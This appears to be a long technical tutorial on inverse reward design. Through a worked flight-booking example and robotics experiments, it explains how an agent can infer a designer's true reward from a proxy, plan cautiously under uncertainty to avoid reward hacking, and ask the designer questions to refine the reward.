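When the program later compares the $10 overnight flight with the $12 daytime one, A gives a higher reward to the overnight flight and B to the daytime one. The program can detect this disagreement before it buys anything, which it couldn't do if it treated the proxy as correct. But it still can't tell which candidate is right. It could avoid flights on which its candidates disagree, or somebody could supply new evidence. He and Dragan ask the designer about another environment, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people for preferences and use them to repair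 the proxy.

### What the normalising constant does

Without $Z(w)$, the program would learn nothing about stops either. Candidates A and C both give the $7 nonstop a true reward of −7, so the numerator is the same for both. They differ in the reward they give the flight she passed over, −11 under A and −6 under C, and that reward affects the fraction only through $Z$.

The constant also stops the inference from favouring candidates that score everything highly. If a $2 booking fee is added to both development flights, every exponential in the numerator and denominator shrinks by the same factor, so the posterior doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any constant shift in the features.

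Because of $Z$, the answer also depends on which proxies the designer could have written. In the example, two of the four proxies lead to the nonstop. Suppose she had ten proxies and nine of them led to it. Even a designer who didn't mind stops would then often choose one of the nine, so her choice is weaker evidence. If A and C are the only candidates, with equal priors and $\beta=1$, the posterior for A is 79% with the four proxies and 57% with the ten. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes this set of options directly, and that a wrong guess about it can make the inference worse.

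### Why the constant is hard to compute

With four proxies and two flights, $Z$ takes a few seconds to compute on a calculator. But a designer who sets six numerical weights has an endless choice of proxies, and for each one the program has to solve a full planning problem to work out how the agent would behave. Each candidate true reward also has its own $Z$.

Statisticians have met this structure elsewhere. The usual way to explore a complicated posterior is the Metropolis algorithm, which wanders among the candidates and decides whether to move from $w$ to $w'$ by comparing their posterior probabilities. It needs only the ratio

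$$\frac{P(w'\mid\tilde w,M)}{P(w\mid\tilde w,M)}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w'\cdot\tilde\phi)\,P(w')}{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)\,P(w)}\times\frac{Z(w)}{Z(w')}$$

The algorithm is useful because the overall constant in Bayes' rule cancels out of this ratio, but the two $Z$ terms do not cancel, since they belong to different candidates. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, call such a posterior *doubly intractable* because the algorithm gives an exact answer only after infinitely many steps, and each step requires an infeasible calculation. They found exact methods for some problems of this kind, but those methods need perfect samples from the model that corresponds to the designer model here. Researchers in reward design have used approximations instead.

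The behaviour under a proxy does not depend on which true reward the program is evaluating, so Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each proxy, save the resulting trajectories, and reuse them for every candidate true reward. This saved a lot of computation, because most of their experiments had a million candidates.

### Sampling proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The program draws some weight vectors, plans with each one, and adds up the exponentials. They found that it helped to include the candidate itself among the sampled proxies:

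$$\hat Z(w)=\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\phi_w)+\sum_i\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\phi_i)$$

where $\phi_w$ holds the feature totals from planning with $w$. (Their paper prints the first term without the exponential, apparently by mistake.)

The extra term helps because a random sample will probably miss the behaviour that $w$ rates highest if very few proxies produce it. $\hat Z(w)$ then comes out too small, and the candidate looks more probable than it should. Planning with $w$ itself finds that behaviour directly. However, this adds one planning problem for each candidate, and those plans cannot all be prepared in advance if the candidates come from a continuous range.

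In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) estimate the constant with a plain average over sampled proxies, then run the Metropolis algorithm with the estimates. Like them, He and Dragan estimate the constant by sampling, but they represent the posterior with a *particle filter*, a collection of weight vectors that approximates the distribution. They start with a uniform prior. When the designer supplies a proxy, the program scores every vector with the designer model and draws a new collection in proportion to the scores, so the new collection tends to contain several copies of likely vectors and few or none of the unlikely ones. If the proxy has to work in several environments, the exponent in the designer model sums the true rewards from all of them.

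He and Dragan's program also compares possible next environments, which requires solving a planning problem for every vector in every environment it considers. For example, 1,000 vectors and 100 environments would require 100,000 plans in each round. He and Dragan could run the plans together in large batches because their simulated car has smooth, known dynamics, but they note that this is not feasible for planning problems in general.

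### Treating the proxy as demonstrations

The other approximation borrows from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a demonstrator with true weights $w$ follows trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $\exp(w\cdot\phi(\xi))$. They replace the sum over proxies with an integral over trajectories:

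$$\hat P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\exp(w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\int\exp(w\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}P(w)$$

The fraction is the probability of one demonstration with feature totals $\tilde\phi$. Raising it to the power $\beta$ gives the probability of $\beta$ such demonstrations. The program therefore runs the agent on the proxy in the development environment, records its behaviour, and treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. A larger $\beta$ means the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

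For Alice, the behaviour is buying the $7 nonstop. With $\beta=1$, a demonstrator would choose that flight with probability 0.982 under candidate A and 0.269 under C. Both probabilities are exactly double those from the four proxies, so the posterior is the same. With $\beta=3$, the posteriors differ. Starting from even odds between A and C, three demonstrations leave C at 2%, while the designer model with four proxies leaves it at 4.5%. Candidates A and B remain tied under both methods, since a demonstration on daytime flights contains no more information about overnight flights than the proxy did.

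This version no longer needs a list of proxies or a plan for each. It still needs an integral over every possible trajectory for each candidate, but this problem is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, and Jeon and colleagues mention several existing ways to estimate the integral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the approximation works because a proxy only indicates which behaviour is good in the training environment.

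### A comparison with language

People make similar inferences in conversation. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe inverse reward design as its counterpart for rewards.

The standard mathematical account is the rational speech act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one word to pick out an object. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of one half each.

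The speaker chooses words according to how well they would work on that literal listener. For the blue circle, "circle" works every time and "blue" half the time, so she says "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so she says "blue" with probability 1/2. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, "blue" now means the blue square with probability

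$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3}=0.6$$

The same three roles appear in reward design. An agent that maximises the proxy is the literal listener, the designer is the speaker, and the program that infers the true reward is the pragmatic listener. The speaker model also has a rationality parameter, and her choices become more reliable as it increases. Jeon and colleagues show that the two models are mathematically the same when the designer gives the robot instructions in words.

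But the speaker and the designer have different aims, so their omissions mean different things. The speaker wants her listener to end up with the right belief. If Alice described her tastes to a travel agent and never mentioned overnight flights, the agent could reasonably guess that she doesn't mind them. The designer in the model only wants good behaviour in the development environment, so she has no reason to mention anything that makes no difference there. Real designers probably fall somewhere in between. Alice forgot about overnight flights, but another designer might leave the term out because she doesn't care about them, and the inference treats both omissions alike.

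The model also assumes that the designer expects the agent to take her reward literally. If she knows that a program will interpret it and ask her questions, she may write less carefully and wait to be asked.

### Limits of the inference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they don't expect the method to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They give the example of a robot that perceives each type of ground in a grid world as amounts of red, green and blue. The targets are yellow, the grass is green and the lava is red. Since yellow is red plus green, a target's score is the sum of the scores for lava and grass. Any weights that make both lava and grass bad therefore make the targets bad too.

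Bayes' rule can't assign probability to a reward function that isn't among the candidates. If Alice's program considered only A and C, it would give A a probability of 79%, even though she wants neither. Mindermann and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. When the true reward included interactions between features but the program assumed a plain weighted sum, its posterior became highly concentrated while its regret in new environments stayed high. The program did much better when its candidates included rewards with interactions, even though the designer's proxies were still weighted sums.

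He and Dragan's method lets the designer add a feature partway through. The program then has to recompute the posterior from every earlier proxy, with the new feature's weight included.

Another limit of the model is that it treats a designer's errors as independent. To combine several proxies, Ratner and colleagues multiply their probabilities, assuming that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. But a designer who overlooks something once is likely to overlook it again, especially if she writes each new proxy by editing an earlier one.

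Suppose the next development environment offers the $10 overnight flight and the $12 daytime one. Alice doesn't notice the departure time, so she accepts a proxy that buys the overnight flight. If half of the available proxies would buy the overnight flight, half would buy the daytime one, and $\beta=1$, the probability of B, the correct candidate, falls from 50% to 23%. After the same oversight in three such environments, it falls to 3%, because the program treats a single repeated oversight as three independent pieces of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic mistakes to future work. Later studies of real designers test the model directly.

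Planning limits how well the method scales. If the agent learns by trial and error, each term in $Z$ could require a full training run, and He and Dragan call the obvious approach intractable. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) in an interview that the Bayesian inference then available was not good enough to track this kind of uncertainty in a system advanced enough to pose a threat, but he still expected it to be useful in nearer-term systems.

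*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated to some degree, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward consistent with that correlation. This method doesn't model the designer, so it doesn't require an estimate of $\beta$, but someone still has to decide how strong the correlation is.

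## Acting while the true reward is still uncertain

Alice's program still assigns equal probability to candidates A (no penalty for flying overnight) and B (a penalty of 3), and it has to choose between the $10 overnight flight and the $12 daytime one.

One option is to maximise expected reward. The overnight flight has a cost of 10 under A and 13 under B, which averages 11.5. The daytime flight has a cost of 12 under both, so the program buys the overnight one. It would have done the same if it had been certain that the penalty was 1.5. For any weighted sum of features,

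$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\cdot\phi(\xi)\right]=\mathbb{E}[w]\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

so maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that does this ignores the uncertainty that the inference worked to recover.

The average can still be better than the proxy. If the daytime flight had cost $11, the program would have bought it, while a program that took Alice's proxy literally would have bought the overnight one. But this depends on the prior, and here overnight flights are neutral or bad under both candidates. If an unfamiliar feature is as likely to be good as bad under the prior, and there is no evidence about it from development, its average weight is zero. The agent then acts as if the designer had left the feature out, which is the mistake the inference was supposed to catch.

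### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight vectors $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

The overnight flight's worst-case cost is 13 and the daytime flight's is 12, so Alice's program now buys the daytime flight. This choice saves her the equivalent of $1 if she dislikes flying overnight, but wastes $2 if she doesn't mind it.

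A second version takes the minimum separately at each step:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_t\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot's shortest route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, neither of which appeared in development, and the program has drawn only two weight vectors. The first gives lava −10 and ice +8, and the second gives lava +8 and ice −10. The route totals −2 under both, so the whole-trajectory rule selects it over a detour that scores −5. The per-step rule takes −10 for lava from the first vector and −10 for ice from the second, so it scores the route at −20 and selects the detour.

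Weights that penalise both lava and ice fit the development evidence just as well, but by chance the sample included none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. They suspect this is because it can rely on a different sampled vector to penalise each type of terrain, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single vector that penalises all of them. The per-step rule is also easier to plan with, because the minimum at each state is an ordinary reward. However, it can guard against combinations of penalties that no plausible reward contains.

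### Cautious choices need a reference point

Worst-case planning has the flaw that its choice can depend on how a candidate's preferences are written down. Averaging does not have this problem. Suppose candidate B had a $3 bonus for flying by day instead of a $3 penalty for flying overnight. The difference between any two flights would be the same as before, so B would still describe the same preferences. But the overnight flight would now cost 10 under both candidates, while the daytime flight would cost 12 under A and 9 under B. The worst-case cost would be 10 for the overnight flight and 12 for the daytime flight, so the program would switch to the overnight flight.

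Adding a constant to every option's features shifts the scores by a different amount under each candidate reward function, so it can change which candidate is worst for a given option. In an extreme case from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the shift sets all of one action's features to zero. That action then scores zero under every candidate, so the agent takes it unless the alternative is better under all of them.

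Their remedy is to subtract a reference score $c_i$ for each sampled vector and maximise the minimum of $w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)-c_i$. They tried three references:

- **The initial state.** An agent that is very unsure tends to stay where it is.
- **The feature totals from training.** Here $c_i=w_i\cdot\tilde\phi$, where $\tilde\phi$ comes from optimising the proxy in the development environment. An unsure agent tries to reproduce what it would have done there.
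- **The other available trajectories.** Here $c_i=\log\int\exp(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, which is large when the environment offers a lot of reward under $w_i$.

For Alice, the initial state is having no ticket, and the training behaviour is buying the $7 nonstop.

| Reference | Overnight flight (A, B) | Daytime flight (A, B) | Program buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | −10, −13 | −12, −12 | Daytime |
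| The $7 nonstop from development | −3, −6 | −5, −5 | Daytime |
| The other flights on offer | −0.13, −1.31 | −2.13, −0.31 | Overnight |

The last reference leads to a different purchase because it works much like regret. Alice can lose at most 1 compared with the better choice if she buys the overnight flight, but she can lose 2 if she buys the daytime flight.

The training reference did best in the preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the right reference to depend on the situation.

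Language model researchers later met the same problem. They train a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the scores from two equally good models can differ by any constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the minimum score across several such models is therefore meaningless, and adds a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures its penalty for unfamiliar answers from the average features of earlier training examples, which is similar to the reference point that worked best for the robot.

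### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method under four conditions in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer writes her proxy reward for a training map with 70% dirt, 30% grass and no lava. The test maps have 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

| Condition | What the reward is based on | How lava causes trouble |
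|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training gives no reason to trust the proxy's weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Dirt, grass and target indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and a target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a distribution that depends on the terrain | The proxy gives lava an arbitrary score |
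| Classifier features | A classifier's verdict of dirt, grass or target, based on the same 50 numbers | The classifier can mistake lava for a target |

In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxy at random. In the other two, the designer had in mind rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains. For classifier features, they applied those values directly to the classifier's output.

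The experiments compared a robot that maximised the proxy with robots that inferred a posterior over the true reward and planned for the worst case, using either of the two approximations to the normalising constant. The cautious robots entered lava in a smaller share of runs. In the reward-hacking condition, they tended to head for a target that both sensors recognised. Results with raw observations, in which no single feature stood for lava, largely matched those with simple indicators.

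Every method did worse with classifier features. The robot classified each cell before scoring it, so there was a good chance that at least one lava cell on the map would look like a target and attract the literal robot. Inference also got worse, because the program had to explain the behaviour with linear weights on the 50 numbers, but the classifier's output is a non-linear function of them. The program also had to estimate how uncertain those weights were.

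This is good evidence that the method can avoid a hazard the designer forgot. But the measure counts only entries into lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planning rule using the feature sets from the first two conditions. They did not report results for a robot that inferred the posterior and then averaged over it, so the results don't separate the benefit of the inference from the benefit of caution. In a more realistic setting, *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) used cautious weights learned from a few demonstrations to steer a simulated robot around dangerous terrain in three dimensions.

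### Between the average and the worst case

Worst-case planning ignores how probable each candidate is. If Alice's program gave candidate B a probability of only 1%, it would still pay $2 extra to guard against it. A common compromise, borrowed from finance, is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. For a continuous distribution,

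$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\mathbb{E}\left[X\mid X\le \text{VaR}_\alpha[X]\right]$$

where $X$ is a policy's return under the uncertain reward and $\text{VaR}_\alpha$ is the cut-off for the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha=0.95$, it covers the worst 5%. If B has a probability of 1%, the worst 5% for the overnight flight is one part B to four parts A. The average cost there is 10.6, and the program buys the flight. If B has a probability of one half, the whole tail is B. The cost is then 13, and the program buys the daytime flight.

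Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this with the average. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives average-reward planning, while setting it to 0 considers only the tail. If the two candidates are equally likely and $\alpha=0.95$, Alice's program buys the overnight flight when $\lambda$ is above 2/3. Brown and colleagues let the user choose $\lambda$, since a car facing an unfamiliar object should be more careful than a vacuum cleaner facing an unfamiliar floor pattern. The method works with any posterior over rewards, including one from inverse reward design.

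Their first experiment uses a factory machine that ages through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is usually cheap but may be very costly, especially late in the machine's life. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\lambda=1$, the best policy never replaces anything. With $\lambda=0$, it replaces parts some of the time in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ lower the expected return a little but greatly improve the worst 1% of cases.

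In the second experiment, a robot saw one demonstration that stayed on white cells and avoided red ones, then started in a part of the grid the demonstration didn't cover. The choice of reference changed its behaviour here too. When Brown and colleagues set $\lambda=0$ and scored the robot by its total return, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalised too and the shortcut crossed fewer cells. When they scored it relative to the demonstrator, it avoided red cells completely.

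BROIL solves a linear program, which took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states once the posterior was available. The linear program needs a finite set of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removed both restrictions with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by trial and error. It scores each batch of attempts under every sampled reward, then gives extra weight to the rewards under which the current policy does badly.

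In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal sooner by crossing a grey area. Crossing it changed the score by +5 on average, but with a 5% chance of −500. The robot drove straight through at high values of $\lambda$ and went around at low values. Training became unstable near $\lambda=0$, where the policy did worse than the $\lambda=0.2$ policy both on average and in the tail.

Two other tests compared PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX, which infers the same kind of posterior from people's preferences but optimises the average reward. In TrashBot, a robot was meant to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In the other test, a robot arm was meant to reach a target, and sometimes a region that no demonstration had entered was in the way.

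| Task and measure | Average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, the cautious robot also collected more rubbish. The average reward gave about as much credit for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so a robot following it had little reason to collect any. Many of the sampled rewards penalised the white area, so the cautious robot had to pick up rubbish to do well under those too. In the arm test, the two methods' times at the target varied too much to tell them apart.

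The TrashBot preferences were three comparisons between demonstrations by one of the researchers. Javed and colleagues report the result for the best value of $\lambda$, which was 0.8. In a boxing video game, where PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method exceeded 1.7, the best value was 0.3. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose $\lambda$ by its results in this way.

Research on language models has led to similar rules. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and points out that if one badly overrates an answer, their average score can still be high enough for the optimiser to exploit. The paper's more cautious alternatives are to take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models.

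Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate or are limits of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

The formula gives the average when $\tau$ is very large and approaches the worst case as $\tau$ approaches zero. Alice's program would switch from the overnight flight to the daytime one at a $\tau$ of about 2.1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. Otherwise, this shortcut can be wrong. With $\tau=0.5$, it gives the overnight flight a cost of 13.75, which is worse than either candidate allows. Hahami and colleagues also explain that the worst case can do worse than the average when there are few reward models or they share the same errors, because the minimum ignores what the other models contribute.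 Their argument is mathematical, and they don't test the formula by training a model.

### What caution costs

Recent experiments suggest that the benefit of caution can be small. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from five short demonstrations in each of 100 random grid worlds. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. With an accurate but slow inference method, planning for the worst 10% of the posterior raised the average return in that tail from 59.9 to 62.1, a difference within the margin of error. Returns under the true reward hardly changed, at 75.8 against 75.4. With their own faster approximation, the average return in the tail rose by less than a point, and the return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9.

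Bajgar and colleagues also scored the truly best policy by the same tail measure. It got −4.1, because it crossed squares that the demonstrations hadn't covered and that might have been bad. An agent that planned only to do well on this measure would reject the best policy for a more familiar one.

This drawback grows with the range of rewards the agent considers possible. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) observes that if the range is too wide, the agent hardly departs from its reference behaviour, since some reward in the set will penalise almost any change. One remedy is to consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tested this in simulations of traffic and pandemic policy. The method gave the best worst-case results when the features were right, but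 did less well when the evaluation used features the agent had not seen in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out the basic problem, which is that a robot that avoids lava because it has never seen lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Changing $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ only changes how often the robot misses good surprises and how often it runs into bad ones, because the posterior contains nothing that distinguishes the two. They suggest that the robot use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

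Asking a question can improve the outcome more than any change to the planning rule. If Alice's program asked her about overnight flights before buying, it would buy the overnight flight at a cost of 10 if A is right and the daytime flight at a cost of 12 if B is right. The expected cost is 11, compared with 11.5 for averaging and 12 for the worst-case rule. Her answer would also help with every later purchase.

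Caution is still useful while the agent waits for answers. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the agent asks questions about each new batch of environments and plans cautiously until it has learned the reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that maximises expected value almost all the time and hands over to a mentor less and less often. According to the paper, an agent in fully general environments can't guarantee safety without some outside guidance.

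Help may also come too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that have to behave safely on their own, at least in the short term. In its example, an agent faces two unknown actions, one with unlimited upside and the other with unlimited downside, and can only guess which is which. A safe fallback would avoid the guess. Alice's program has one, because it can wait for her reply before it buys, but a car that meets something unfamiliar at highway speed can't wait for its designer.

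## What the designer is asked to provide

Alice's program can wait for her reply, but it needs a question she can answer well. So far she has only written rewards that had to work on every set of flights she tuned on. The program could also let her write a separate reward for each set, pick a reward from a short list, or say which of two purchases she prefers. These tasks differ in difficulty and in how much her answers reveal.

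### One reward for every environment or one for each

Suppose Alice tunes on two pairs of daytime flights. The first is the familiar $7 nonstop and $6 flight with a stop, and she wants the nonstop. In the second, the nonstop costs $14 and the flight with a stop still costs $6. Avoiding a stop is worth only $5 to her, so she wants the cheaper flight.

In *joint design*, the usual method, she looks for a single reward that gets both purchases right. If she writes price + *a* × stop, *a* has to lie between 1 and 8. Such a value is easy to find with one weight and two environments, but with more of each, a change that fixes the reward in one environment often breaks it in another.

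Ratner and colleagues proposed *independent design*, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. She might write price + 20 × stop for the first pair and price alone for the second. Each reward works on the pair she wrote it for but would fail on the other. Averaging them doesn't help, because the average has a stop penalty of 10, which would lead to buying the $14 nonstop.

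Multiplying their probabilities under the designer model works better:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\ \propto\ P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,M_i)$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the proxy she wrote for environment $M_i$. Only the purchases affect the result, so it doesn't matter that her formulas contradict each other. For example, if the candidate penalties for a stop are 0, 5 and 10 with equal priors, $\beta=1$, and half of the available proxies lead to each flight, the posterior is 20% for 0, 71% for 5 and 9% for 10. The average penalty is 4.4, which gets both purchases right. Ratner and colleagues plan with this average.

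The researchers compared the two methods on people they recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set the weights of different terrains on five grid maps, none of which contained every terrain. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Every participant used both methods, and the researchers measured regret in new environments. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

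This comparison gives independent design one advantage, because the robot took the joint reward literally but inferred a posterior from the separate ones. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the same inference to the joint reward. This lowered its regret, but independent design still did significantly better in both studies. The formula suggests that the remaining difference comes from people getting the behaviour wrong more often, or more badly, when they had to satisfy all the environments at once. A designer who made no mistakes would produce the same behaviour in each environment under either method, so the two posteriors would be identical.

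In three follow-up studies on grid maps, each with 80 people, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

| What varied | Clearest advantage | Smaller or no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| How many rewards produce the right path on each map | Many rewards work | Few rewards work: no significant gain in regret |
| How many of the five terrains each map contains | Three or four | Two or all five: the methods perform about the same |
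| Number of maps | Five | Three, seven or nine: no significant time saving, though regret is still lower |

Independent design helps when it is easy to write a reward for each environment but hard to write one for all of them together. If every map contains all five terrains, the designer has to balance all five weights each time, so splitting up the work helps her little. However, few rewards produce the right path on a difficult map, so finding one narrows down the true reward. Ratner and colleagues measured lower regret on such maps.

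All these studies left out part of a designer's job. To give everyone the same goal, the researchers showed participants the path that the true reward would produce and asked for weights that reproduced it. Participants therefore never had to decide what good behaviour was or notice a problem unprompted, so an oversight like Alice's about overnight flights could not have occurred.

Experts also find it hard to set many weights at once. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The practitioners had to match the preferences of an expert who had compared pairs of video clips. After every change, all of them could see each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw a score,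 from −1 to 1, for how well their reward agreed with the expert.

Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. The group with the score also reported a 30% lower workload. With five or six people in each group, the size of these effects is very uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand was still too much work and went on to learn rewards from comparisons.

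### Choosing from a short list

When Alice can write any reward she likes, her answer mostly shows which behaviour she considers best. Suppose an environment offers three nonstop flights: a $7 daytime flight, a $10 overnight flight and a $12 daytime flight. She will write a reward that leads to the $7 flight, which is her favourite whether or not she minds flying overnight. Suppose also that the two earlier candidates, A with no penalty for overnight flights and B with a penalty of 3, have equal priors. If $\beta=1$ and equal shares of the proxies lead to each flight, her answer raises the probability of B from 50% to only 51%.

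In active inverse reward design, Mindermann and colleagues have the program restrict her choice. It might offer her only these two rewards:

- a higher price is better
- a lower price is better, and an overnight flight earns a bonus of 10

The first reward leads to the $12 daytime flight and the second to the $10 overnight flight. Both rewards are absurd descriptions of what she wants, and both flights are worse than the $7 one. But she has to pick, and she prefers the daytime flight because its true cost is 12, while the overnight flight's is 13. Her answer raises the probability of B to 86%. By leaving out every reward that leads to her favourite flight, the program learns how she ranks the others, which matters later when the favourite isn't available.

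A designer's free choice of one proxy reveals less than a full ranking would. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of ten proxies gives at most 3.3 bits of information, because there are only ten possible answers. A series of questions about pairs could reveal the order of all ten, which has 3,628,800 possibilities, or 21.8 bits.

The program picks the list with the largest expected information gain. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100, so Mindermann and colleagues build the list greedily, adding whichever reward increases that gain the most at each step. This takes about 500 evaluations, all of which can reuse saved trajectories, so the designer doesn't have to wait for planning.

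In their other type of question, the program chooses a few weights for the designer to set and fixes the values of the rest. In the three-flight example, the program could fix the price weight so that expensive flights score higher, then ask Alice for the overnight weight. If she gives overnight flights a bonus of more than 2, the agent buys the $10 flight. Otherwise it buys the $12 one. She faces the same choice as before, but makes it by moving a slider and watching the purchase change.

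Mindermann and colleagues tested these questions on simulated designers in two settings. One was a flight shop with 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. The other was a small grid with 20 hot or cold objects, where the agent had to learn which ones to approach. After each of 20 questions, they measured regret in 100 new environments.

After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret than a free choice among all the rewards. Longer lists did better on the first question, because the program could not yet identify the best behaviour. Lists chosen for information gain did much better than random ones, and the greedy method matched a search through 10,000 random lists. Questions about a single weight also worked well. Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with a large set of options and moving to small ones, to combine the strengths of both.

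A real designer may find the questions harder than a simulated one does. Two bad behaviours can be bad in different ways, and a person may struggle to say which is worse. The experiments assumed that people choose as accurately from a long list as from a short one, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They expected people to be more accurate with short lists but did not run a user study.

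No choice of list can help with a feature that is absent from the development environment. If that environment has only daytime flights, candidates A and B will stay tied no matter how many questions Alice answers. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest designing new environments to address it.

### Comparing behaviour to repair a written reward

When the list has only two rewards, Alice is really comparing two purchases. The program could skip the rewards and show her the purchases directly. The designer model then becomes

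$$P(\xi_1\text{ preferred to }\xi_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\left[R(\xi_1)-R(\xi_2)\right]\right),\qquad\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption when learning rewards from human preferences. Mindermann and colleagues still preferred to ask about rewards. They argued that there are far fewer rewards than trajectories to search, and that a trajectory optimal for some reward is easier to understand than a random one.

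Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed, uses both kinds of answer. A person writes a proxy $\tilde R$ once, and comparisons then train a neural network $g$ to correct it:

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\tilde R(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

The method also needs a *reference policy*, some existing way of doing the task that need not be very good. It repeats four steps:

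1. Train an agent on the current reward $\hat R$, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Record trajectories from that agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in each pair, always taking one from each source.
4. Retrain the correction on all the answers collected so far.

Comparing the agent's trajectories with the reference policy's will expose any loophole the agent has found, because trajectories that exploit it will look bad next to ordinary behaviour. Comparing two trajectories from the same agent would reveal less, since both might exploit the loophole.

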